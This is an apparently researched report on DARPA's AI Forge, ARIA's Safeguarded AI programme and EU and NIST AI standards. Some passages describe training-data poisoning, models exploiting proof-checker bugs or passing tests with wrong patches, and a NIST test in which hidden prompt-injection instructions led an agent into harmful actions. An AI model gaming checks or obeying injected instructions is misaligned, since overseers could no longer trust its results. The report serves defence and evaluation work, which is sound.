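AI Forge grew out of America's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 White House document that called for a DARPA programme on AI interpretability (understanding why an AI system behaves as it does), control and adversarial robustness. DARPA developed the programme with the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, and works closely with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

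In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. According to *AI Forge*, the report DARPA published that June, the participants agreed on the challenges, and DARPA also drew on the Action Plan and talks with its authors. DARPA set five challenges on each subject and intends to update them every six months.

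The report doesn't name the companies or mention any disagreements, so outsiders can't tell which problems the workshop rejected. AI companies are worth inviting because they know a lot about how their models fail. But they also have an interest in how others judge those models, and might well prefer measures on which their own products do well. DARPA advertises AI Forge to these companies as a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems".

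The control challenges are to keep AI systems within set limits, correct them while they run, and trace where their components came from.

### Predicting what a classifier will miss

The first interpretability challenge is to find the internal causes of a model's behaviour, so that operators can predict its failures. DARPA criticises many current methods for showing only that some feature of the input mattered.

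Suppose the truck's classifier misses 80 people in 1,000 photographs taken at dusk. A researcher suspects a group of the network's internal signals that becomes active in low light, so she switches those signals off and runs the same photographs again. If the misses fall to 15, and switching off other groups of the same size makes almost no difference, she has good evidence that this group causes many of the failures.

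Predicting the classifier's failures is the harder test. She takes 1,000 new photographs of people in fog and uses those signals to list the people it will miss, before anyone sees its answers. Suppose it misses 100 people, and her list contains 90 of them along with 40 people it detected. Her method has predicted 90% of the failures, and 31% of its warnings were false.

An army could put figures like these in a contract. It would also want to know how well an experienced tester could do without looking inside the network, since fog is an obvious source of trouble. If the developers retrain the classifier, the signals may no longer have the same function, so the researcher would have to repeat the analysis.

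### Limiting the damage from poisoned data

The first robustness challenge concerns data poisoning, one of the problems GARD studied. DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee the integrity of training data on the scale of the internet, and warns that even a small, fixed number of doctored files can create a hidden weakness. Researchers should therefore assume that some of the data is bad. One of the report's suggestions is a provable limit on how much a suspect part of the data can influence the model.

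Developers can get such a limit for a small classifier in a fairly simple way. In the earlier example, an attacker slipped 50 mislabelled photographs of people wearing a badge into a training set of 100,000. The developers could divide the photographs into 301 groups, using a fixed rule that assigns each photograph to a group and depends only on the photograph itself. They could then train a separate classifier on each group and have the 301 classifiers vote.

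Each doctored photograph is in only one group, so 50 of them can corrupt at most 50 classifiers. Suppose that 220 classifiers vote "person" and 81 vote "empty road". Even if 50 of the "person" votes changed sides, the result would be:

220 − 50 = 170 for "person"

81 + 50 = 131 for "empty road"

No set of 50 inserted photographs could therefore have changed this answer. This holds even if the developers never find the photographs or know anything about the badge. If the vote had been 170 to 131, 50 changes could have reversed it, so there would be no guarantee for that picture.

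This method loses accuracy because each classifier learns from only about 330 photographs. Developers usually make up for a shortage of data by starting from a model someone else has trained. If all 301 classifiers started from the same poisoned model, they could all share its weakness, and the calculation would no longer hold. Training hundreds of separate copies of a large language model would cost too much. The challenge therefore remains, even though the small version has a solution.

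### From a list of challenges to requirements

With some work, the poisoning challenge could become a requirement. A buyer could demand, for example, that for 95% of an agreed set of test photographs, the answer stay the same whichever 50 photographs an attacker inserted into the training data. An assessor could check this by counting the classifiers' votes, provided the developers showed that they had trained the classifiers separately. The figure of 50 would still be a guess about how many photographs an attacker could insert.

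The interpretability challenge is further from that point. DARPA asks for methods that let operators "accurately predict, explain, and audit" a model's behaviour. Assessors can score predictions, as in the fog example, but they could easily disagree about whether an explanation was good enough. The Orange Book's evaluators argued at length over the much simpler phrase "named object".

DARPA's report sets no pass marks for any of the 15 challenges. This is reasonable for research, since a threshold set too early may be impossible to meet or may favour one method. DARPA seems to recognise the gap, because the fifth robustness challenge is to develop common measures and benchmarks credible enough to support certification. If researchers meet that challenge, they will supply much of what the other robustness challenges lack. But a benchmark with fixed attacks would share Armory's weakness against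 adaptive attackers.

The six-monthly updates suit a fast-changing field, but a developer can't build to a target that changes twice a year. A contract would have to cite a dated version, as defence contracts already do with MIL-STD-882.

It is also unclear who would demand such a contract. DARPA chose these problems partly because they offer companies no immediate commercial payoff, so they lack commercial demand, one of the two kinds of demand that GAO linked to successful transition. The agencies at the workshop showed interest, but the report doesn't commit them to buying anything.

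The research had hardly begun by late 2026. In its June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA promised a summer launch, but in October its programme page still described the forum that is to run the projects as a plan and named no funded teams. DARPA had received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities to describe what they could contribute, but these were not project proposals. According to GovSignals, which hosts a site for the programme, university teams will pitch their ideas, a governing council will choose among them, and Riverside Research, a non-profit company, will handle the contracts. DARPA expects to pay between $750,000 and $3 million, or sometimes more, for each project of up to a year. A 12-month project that started in autumn 2026 would not demonstrate its results until autumn 2027, after DARPA was due to have revised the list twice.

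## The United Kingdom's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK government set up in 2022 as a British version of DARPA, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. The programme started in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. It had been running for two years and had changed direction once when DARPA announced AI Forge. Unlike DARPA, ARIA is a civilian body. Its sponsor is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, so it has no associated armed service that might buy the results.

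### The original gatekeeper plan

*Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that programme director Ammann published in May 2026, summarises the original 2024 plan. ARIA wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade the world to deploy such AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a checker that blocks anything without a valid proof.

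Suppose an electricity company wants AI to balance its grid. The gatekeeper needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid behaves under conditions such as a drop in wind. It also needs a safety specification, such as a limit on how far the grid's frequency may drift. An AI system, shut off from the outside world, designs a controller that decides when batteries charge and discharge. The AI system also produces a proof certificate, which shows mathematically that the controller meets the specification within the world model. The gatekeeper checks the certificate and lets the controller run only if the certificate is valid.

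The grid suits this plan much better than the unmanned supply truck does, because engineers have good equations for a grid's frequency but none for recognising a person.

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications, and reserved £18 million of the budget for one organisation to do all the machine learning. ARIA's *Phase 2* (2025) advertised for a founding team that would use "securely-boxed AI to train autonomous control systems" and meet high standards of governance and security. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, with a deadline of 1 October (ARIA, 2025).

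### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA never awarded the £18 million and spent it on the tools instead. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, recalled telling colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed.

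Ammann's second reason for the new direction is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials, and made cybersecurity the first application. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, explains that progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper in front of one powerful model is of limited use if attackers can get a similar model without one.

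Dalrymple had separate reasons for moving towards software. He had come to expect AI to change society sooner, and software projects give results faster than physical infrastructure projects. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems as those systems took on longer research tasks.

The argument about AI progress is a good reason not to spend £18 million on abilities that companies will develop themselves, but it is a forecast. General-purpose models may improve without anyone training them to design grid controllers with certificates, since there may be little money in it.

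The lack of international agreement is a weaker reason to give up the demonstration, because ARIA had intended the demonstration to help bring about agreement. It is a good reason only if ARIA believed that even a successful demonstration would come too late, which may be what Ammann means by "timely".

The programme has also given up the gatekeeper, an important safeguard that would have limited what a powerful AI system could do. The new plan uses AI to build software that is harder to attack, and a company that deploys a dangerous model can ignore the plan.

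Some public criticism concerns ARIA's spending in general. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers questioned whether grants to American technology companies and investors served the agency's legal purpose of benefiting Britain. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams. Its cybersecurity funding call normally requires more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK.

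### The toolkit

The tools first need a common language for models. An engineer might describe the grid's frequency with differential equations, equipment breakdowns with a random process that jumps between states, and the controller with computer code. A proof about the whole system has to combine all three. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which are intended to jointly produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and certificates. Many of the projects use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. Ammann compares the programme's highest ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use.

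The programme asks a lot of 22 separate groups. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the projects as closed, including the one on the core representation. This may only mean that their grants had ended as planned.

The languages must also let people say that they don't know a probability exactly. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a sudden drop in wind at between 5% and 10%, and the backup battery fails in 1% of such drops. The chance of losing both wind and battery is then between 0.05% and 0.1%. An attempt to prove that the risk is below 0.08% should fail, even though it would succeed if someone had entered the midpoint of 7.5%.

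The next part is a store for models and proofs, built for many AI agents working at once. It is supposed to accept a claim only with a proof that passes the checker. Suppose a cable can carry 100 amps and the batteries on it draw up to 80. One agent raises the batteries' limit to 95, which is still safe. Meanwhile, another agent finds that the cable can carry only 85, which is still enough for the old limit of 80. Ordinary version control compares lines of text, so it would combine the two changes without a warning if the numbers were in different files. ARIA's store should reject the combination and report that the batteries' 95 amps exceed the cable's 85. It should also recheck only what a change affects, because rechecking everything would take too long.

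If a machine checks every proof, people can spend their time on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding interfaces to help people review these. Suppose a specification requires that no hospital lose power. The interface might show the reviewer a plan that meets this requirement by cutting power to a care home whose residents depend on electric breathing equipment. The reviewer can then correct the specification, but only if someone notices that the plan is unacceptable. No interface can show every case.

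ARIA also funds social scientists to study who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators also need a way to confirm that a certificate belongs to the product on sale and not to another version, which is harder if the maker wants to keep its design secret.

In May 2026 Ammann described most of these features as goals. Research on the tools is fully funded, but the store and the common language are still far from being products a grid operator could buy.

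### How a proof certificate works

Let x be the difference between the grid's frequency and its target, and suppose that the controller halves this difference every second:

x(next) = 0.5x

To prove that the system settles at zero, take the function V = x². One second later its value is:

V(next) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x² = 0.25V

V therefore falls to a quarter of its value at each step. If x starts at 8, it goes to 4, 2 and 1, while V goes from 64 to 16, 4 and 1. V can't be negative and is zero only when x is zero, so as V shrinks towards zero, x must too. This holds for every starting value, which no number of test runs could establish. V is called a Lyapunov function, and it behaves a little like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl.

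Anyone can see that repeated halving leads to zero, so this system hardly needs a certificate. The method becomes useful when quantities affect one another:

x(next) = 0.5x + y

y(next) = 0.5y

An AI might first suggest V = x² + y². The checker can reject this with one counterexample. When x and y are both 1, V rises from 2 to 2.5. The AI uses the counterexample to improve its guess and tries V = x² + 4y², along with this equation:

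V − V(next) = ¾(x − ⅔y)² + (5/3)y²

Squares are never negative, and the right-hand side is zero only when x and y are both zero, so V falls everywhere else. A little more algebra shows that it falls by at least a third each time, so both quantities settle at zero. Finding the number 4 and the two squares took some searching, but the checker only has to multiply out the brackets and see whether the two sides match.

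Similar certificates exist for systems with an element of chance. If V is never negative and never rises on average, the probability of ever reaching a dangerous state is at most:

V at the start ÷ the lowest value of V in any dangerous state

If V starts at 1 and is at least a million in every dangerous state, the risk is at most one in a million. Supporting the same figure by testing would take about three million trials without a failure. However, those trials would be on a real grid, while the certificate covers only a model of the grid.

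When a neural network controls the system, people have little hope of writing V by hand. Researchers can instead train a second neural network to act as V, then check that it has the right properties. Ammann expects checking V to take far less work than finding it. Checking is still harder than multiplying out two brackets, because it must cover every possible state.

### Letting AI write the proofs

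An incorrect proof from an AI wastes computing time, but a sound checker will reject it. ARIA can therefore use large numbers of AI agents to work on proofs without trusting any of them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications that tested whether language models could write code and prove it correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the reasoning, which probably explains part of the gap.

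The benchmark dates from 2025, so newer models may well do better. But the models started with a finished specification, and deciding what security software should guarantee is often the harder job.

Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the toolkit to train their next models. A proof must cover all cases, so a model can't succeed by passing a few tests, as the coding agents did with many of their wrong patches after the AI Cyber Challenge. If this works, ARIA's tools will improve the models, which will in turn make the tools more useful.

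Bugs in the checker then matter much more, because training rewards a model for any proof that the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug. Some bugs could let a model "prove" any statement. ARIA therefore invites teams to verify the proof checkers themselves. People still have to trust some program that nothing else has checked, so it helps to keep that program short enough for experts to read.

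### The cyber-defence call

AI has made it much more urgent to protect ordinary software from attack. Governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. ARIA had opened its £20 million call for cyber-defence projects five months earlier.

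ARIA argues in the call that attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software. An attacker who works only through a network needs an input that makes a program do something its designers didn't intend. If the designers specify every acceptable behaviour and prove that the program never does anything else, no such input exists.

This argument excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical methods such as measuring a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the remaining, purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Stopping all of them would still leave most of that cost, and some attackers would presumably switch to phishing.

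The call provides for three to six Blue Teams, which build software and prove that it has certain security properties, and one independent Red Team, which attacks it. In each eight-week cycle, the Blue Teams build for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Each Blue Team typically has two to four people and gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. ARIA expects each Blue Team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing.

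One suggested target is SSH, software administrators use to log in to computers remotely. A team would start with the parts that read incoming messages and check who is logging in, because a stranger can send them any data. The team's most ambitious goal would be a complete SSH server that could replace an existing one without other changes. Another target is the software that manages a private network built on WireGuard, an encryption protocol. The team would have to prove that only authorised devices can find and reach each computer, even after someone has changed the rules or reported a laptop stolen. ARIA also wants to protect the systems that run AI models, where an attacker might steal a model or read another customer's messages.

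Blue Teams own their software but must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team takes no steps to sell or deploy its software within a year of the project's end, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require an open release. The AI Cyber Challenge required open release from the start but had no comparable rule about use.

The attacks will probably give weaker evidence than those in HACMS, which gave its attackers six weeks at a time. ARIA's Red Team can watch the Blue Teams as they build, which should help a lot, but it has only one week to attack all their systems. AI tools may make up some of the difference. HACMS also had a baseline, because its attackers had first broken into the original vehicles. Attacking existing SSH software with the same time and tools would make a failure to break into the verified version much more informative.

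ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If the first teams started on 1 September 2026 as planned, they finished one full cycle in late October. A second round of applications closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In early December, ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, still invited applications but listed no results from the attacks.

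The programme's older work on applications includes a project called SAILS, in which the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described and looked for the most promising uses. HASH is now working with industrial partners, but ARIA hasn't reported that any of them runs a controller with a certificate.

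### What the proofs leave open

A certificate can be perfectly valid and describe the wrong world. In the grid example, suppose the difference really grows by 10% each second because the batteries respond too late:

x(next) = 1.1x, which gives V(next) = 1.21V

The frequency moves further from its target every second, although the proof about halving contains no mistake. The engineers could protect themselves by proving a broader claim. If the multiplier can be anything from −0.9 to 0.9, V still falls by at least 19% at each step. But they might also have left out a constant disturbance:

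x(next) = 0.5x + 1

This system settles at 2 instead of zero. Searching for a better certificate cannot reveal an effect that is missing from the model. Ammann wants a monitor to compare live measurements with the model and raise an alarm when they disagree, and a certified system could include a backup controller to take over. These safeguards help only if the mismatch shows up early enough and the backup controller doesn't depend on the same modelling mistake.

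Software is an easier subject than the weather because its behaviour is much better defined. With software, the bigger worry is the specification. The suggested WireGuard proof assumes that the system for issuing identities works properly. If an attacker tricks that system into approving his laptop, the network will treat him as an authorised user and still meet its specification.

Proofs about source code also depend on the compiler and the processor. Manufacturers typically describe a processor's behaviour in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, which can be ambiguous. ARIA wants to extend proofs through the compiled program to the hardware, but many of the precise descriptions this requires don't exist yet.

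A checker makes it safe to accept a proof from an untrusted AI, but ARIA also wants AI to help write specifications and models. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help the programme depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. One of her open questions is whether they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### The links to HACMS

Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) shows her still at DARPA in June 2025, promoting formal methods to defence companies. She was still ARIA's incoming chief executive when it announced that it had stopped the machine-learning part of the programme, a decision her predecessor had approved. In the same interview, he proposed a verified firewall for power grids and water systems and cited HACMS as proof that the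 idea could work. Fisher may have influenced the later decision to put cybersecurity first, but the published accounts don't describe her part in it.

On the technical side, Safeguarded AI has taken mainly ideas from HACMS. In both its thesis and its call, ARIA treats HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, and aims to remove its main limitation, the years of expert work behind each proof. The programme's mathematicians are also extending the contracts HACMS used, which state what each component assumes and guarantees. A 2026 paper on Ammann's reading list, by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead ARIA projects, applies this kind of reasoning to Lyapunov functions. Engineers could then build the certificate for a large system from certificates for its parts.

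### Who keeps the tools going after 2027

Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. Work on the tools is open by default, so anyone will be able to continue it. She lists maintenance, documentation, standards and governance among the questions ARIA has yet to answer.

The precedents are mixed. Most of the AI Cyber Challenge's released systems were inactive within a year, while seL4 has lasted since 2009 with the support of a foundation, committed companies and a steady supply of trained graduates. ARIA's toolkit would be harder to maintain than a small kernel because it combines new mathematics, a database, a proof checker and several interfaces. A change to the common language could also invalidate stored proofs, which someone would then have to repair.

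The cyber components are more likely to find users, especially if they can replace existing software without a redesign. ARIA has contacts among infrastructure operators and helps teams look for customers, but it can't require a water company to install a verified firewall. The government's plans of October 2026 include investment in AI tools to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. An operator could use that money to find and patch flaws in its old software, which is quicker than replacing it with verified software.

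## European and American technical standards for AI

Unlike ARIA, the European Union can oblige a water company to meet a requirement. Its AI Act, published in July 2024, imposes duties on companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls safety equipment. The duties are broad, and the EU has asked private standards bodies to work out the technical detail. The United States has no equivalent federal law, but NIST publishes voluntary guidance for companies. By December 2026, neither approach had produced a common pass mark for robustness, the ability to keep working in difficult conditions.

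### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" for each type of product, and standards bodies have written the specifications. For AI, the European Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European committees whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Members and the public can comment on each draft during an enquiry, which is normally followed by a formal vote. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

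After that citation, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. An annex to each standard lists which clauses correspond to which requirements. A company may show compliance in some other way, but it then has to convince the authorities that its method is good enough.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Where applicable, the standards must include "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods for testing whether a system meets them.

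JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting existing international standards, but the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious candidate for quality management. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission cited basic differences over the meaning of "risk". The EU's request defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The word is broader in the international standard, where risk can also include threats to a company's own objectives.

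### Robustness from the law to a test

The unmanned supply truck falls outside the AI Act, which exempts military systems. If a company installed a similar classifier in a road tunnel to turn the signals red when it detects a person on the carriageway, the Act would count the system as high-risk, because it would be a safety component in the management of road traffic.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings. A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks. An engineer can't test for "as resilient as possible", so a more detailed document, such as a technical standard, has to set a measurable threshold.

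The European Commission's request for AI standards has a two-sentence clause on robustness, which tells the standards bodies to write specifications covering everything in the AI Act's paragraph on the subject. The clause on accuracy is more useful because it requires companies to choose a measure, declare the level their system reaches and measure it reliably.

JTC 21 began with a joint draft standard on accuracy and robustness. In its project list, the German standards institute DIN describes the draft as "high-level horizontal requirements" (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2025), meaning that the same text applies to every sector. The committee later split the subject into two projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the robustness project, and DIN gives the same date for accuracy. That was eleven months after the Commission's deadline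 for finished standards.

Developers can choose from published methods. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), a technical report taken from an international one, gives background on ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. It sets no requirements, so the tunnel company would have to design its own test.

It might take 2,000 photographs of people in the tunnel, add simulated exhaust haze with a tool that fits an interface such as MAITE, and count how many people the classifier still detects. Suppose two competing systems get these results:

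| | Detected in clear air | Detected in haze |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 99% | 94% |
| System B | 93% | 92% |

If the standard allowed a drop of at most three percentage points, B would pass and A would fail, although A misses 40 fewer people in the haze. Requiring at least 93% detection in haze would reverse the result. The committee therefore has to decide on the kind of threshold before it can discuss the number.

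It also has to decide how certain the result must be. If the photographs are independent, the 95% margin of error on A's score in haze is:

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0104

A's true detection rate could therefore be as low as 92.96%. A passes if only the measured score has to reach 93%, but narrowly fails if the lower end of the range has to. Neither rule specifies how thick the haze should be, which probably matters more than anything else in the test.

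It is reasonable to omit a numerical threshold, because a horizontal standard has to cover both tunnel signals and exam-marking software, and no single figure would suit both. The Commission allows specifications for particular sectors but generally doesn't require them. JTC 21 could instead copy the approach to accuracy and require each company to derive a threshold from its own risk assessment, declare it before testing and report the result. An assessor could at least check that the company had done this. However, companies would have an incentive to choose an easy threshold, and under the Act most suppliers of stand-alone systems assess their own compliance.

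### Which standards exist

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all of CEN and CENELEC's draft standards and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025. The revised request of 23 June gave them until 31 August, and they missed that deadline too.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure, which they call exceptional and temporary. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote, and that the committee will deal with any comments in the next version.

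The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists no other harmonised standard for the Act.

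Three more drafts reached the enquiry stage in May 2026: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, shows most of the others still in development.

| Subject | Document | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In effect since 14 October 2026 |
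| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from May 2026, publication listed for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from May 2026, publication listed for May 2027 |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and 18283 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |
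| Accuracy and robustness | Planned EN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Projects began in August 2026 |

The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, before the listed date for the logging standard, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace the request. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as large language models. It points their developers to a code of practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

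EN 18286 covers how a company sets up, runs and maintains its quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The tunnel company could follow it, gain the presumption for its internal procedures and still have no agreed way to show that the classifier detects people in haze. Good procedures make careful testing more likely, but a buyer who knows only that a company follows EN 18286 still knows very little about the product. NIST described this danger as "veneer security".

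### Why the high-risk duties moved

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or the tunnel, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

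The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to it on 7 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

Missing standards were the main official reason for delaying the EU's rules on high-risk AI. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, says that late standards and the late appointment of national authorities and assessors made compliance more of a burden than legislators had expected. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, calls the lack of standards the primary rationale for moving the first date. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions that companies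 had also lobbied for looser rules, so the delay may have suited people who cared little about standards.

The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. The final law fixes the dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards exist. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to legal effect. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be ready for December 2027. That seems unlikely for a project that began in August, although the committee can reuse material from the earlier joint draft.

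If the standard is late, the tunnel company will have to justify its own test. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill such gaps. It can also write its own "common specifications", but had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks. Under "map", it describes what the system is for and whom it could harm. It tests the system under "measure" and decides what to do about the results under "manage".

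One outcome under "measure" is that the developer shows the system to be valid and reliable, and documents how far the results apply beyond the test conditions. The tunnel company could use its haze test for this. But NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the framework can't be used to decide whether 94% is good enough either. A 2024 companion for generative AI lists 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions, also without pass marks.

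The framework is still in use, but the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A new administration can ask for such changes to voluntary guidance without passing a law, while the EU's legislators needed more than seven months to change the AI Act's dates.

NIST's security guidance is more technical. A report it finalised in March 2025 names and defines attacks such as evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and describes the limits of known defences. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. A preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, released that December, covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and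 preparing for attackers who use AI. The overlays are the most likely of these to affect what people buy, because federal agencies already have to use the underlying catalogue.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with AI companies. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, with plans to support industry-written standards, encourage open-source protocols that let agents work together, and fund or carry out research on agents' security and identity. At launch, the initiative consisted mainly of consultations and planned research and had no finished standard.

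The work on identity addresses cases such as an agent ordering a €900 brake part for a haulage company. The supplier needs to know which company the agent represents and whether the agent may spend that much, and the company needs a record of who gave the agent permission. With a common protocol, agents would not need a different connection for each supplier, much as MAITE does this for testing tools. This would help even before anyone agrees on how secure an agent should be.

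### When to standardise

A standard that fixes its test method too early can make an AI agent look far safer than it is, as an experiment by the Center shows. In January 2025, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, the Center reported tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used a public set of simulated tasks in which hidden instructions direct the agent to do something harmful. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks against that model, and the best worked 81% of the time.

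Supporters of early standards can reply that a standard doesn't have to list attacks. It could require a skilled team with full access to the system to spend a stated number of weeks devising new ones, much as DARPA did in HACMS. Results would vary with the team's skill, making them harder to compare, but they would be less likely to go out of date.

They can also argue that committees are free to revise a poor standard. This argument is weaker in Europe, where a poor standard can give companies legal protection until the committee revises it. Companies that have paid to comply with the first version may also resist changes.

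Waiting also has drawbacks. If one tunnel supplier reports 94% detection in "moderate haze" and another reports 97% in "light smoke", the buyer can't tell which system is better. When legal duties are also delayed, the public bears some of the harm. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person's knowledge. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, defended the delay as a way to have standards and guidelines ready before the rules apply.

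Her argument is reasonable for a small company that can't afford to work out what "appropriate" means, but it doesn't mean that companies have to wait. A member of JTC 21 argues in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian article whose title calls the delay a gift, that companies should keep preparing because the requirements haven't changed. He expects the standards to make compliance clearer, but no easier. He has a commercial interest in companies continuing to prepare, because some of them are his clients.

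The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of standard. Some standards set a common way to describe a test, including the thickness of the haze, the source of the photographs and the version of the model. These are useful early and do little harm if they need correction. Pass marks are riskier because products that meet them gain a kind of official approval. They could reasonably wait until a sector has experience with the tests. JTC 21 finished its standard on company procedures first, which probably made agreement easier but does little to help buyers compare products.

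### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants disclose their clients. The Ombudsman began an inquiry that September.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that companies have the technical expertise needed to draft the standards and are also their main users. It cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on the quality and risk management standards. The EU also pays consumer, environmental and trade union bodies to take part in standards work, though they still find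 the long process expensive.

This count of experts contradicts the claim that companies have shut everyone else out, but it doesn't show how much influence companies have, who writes the text or who has time to attend every meeting. The "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and the campaigners want to know whether they do. The Commission admitted that it holds no official statistics on whom the experts represent. The drafting bodies' code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations.

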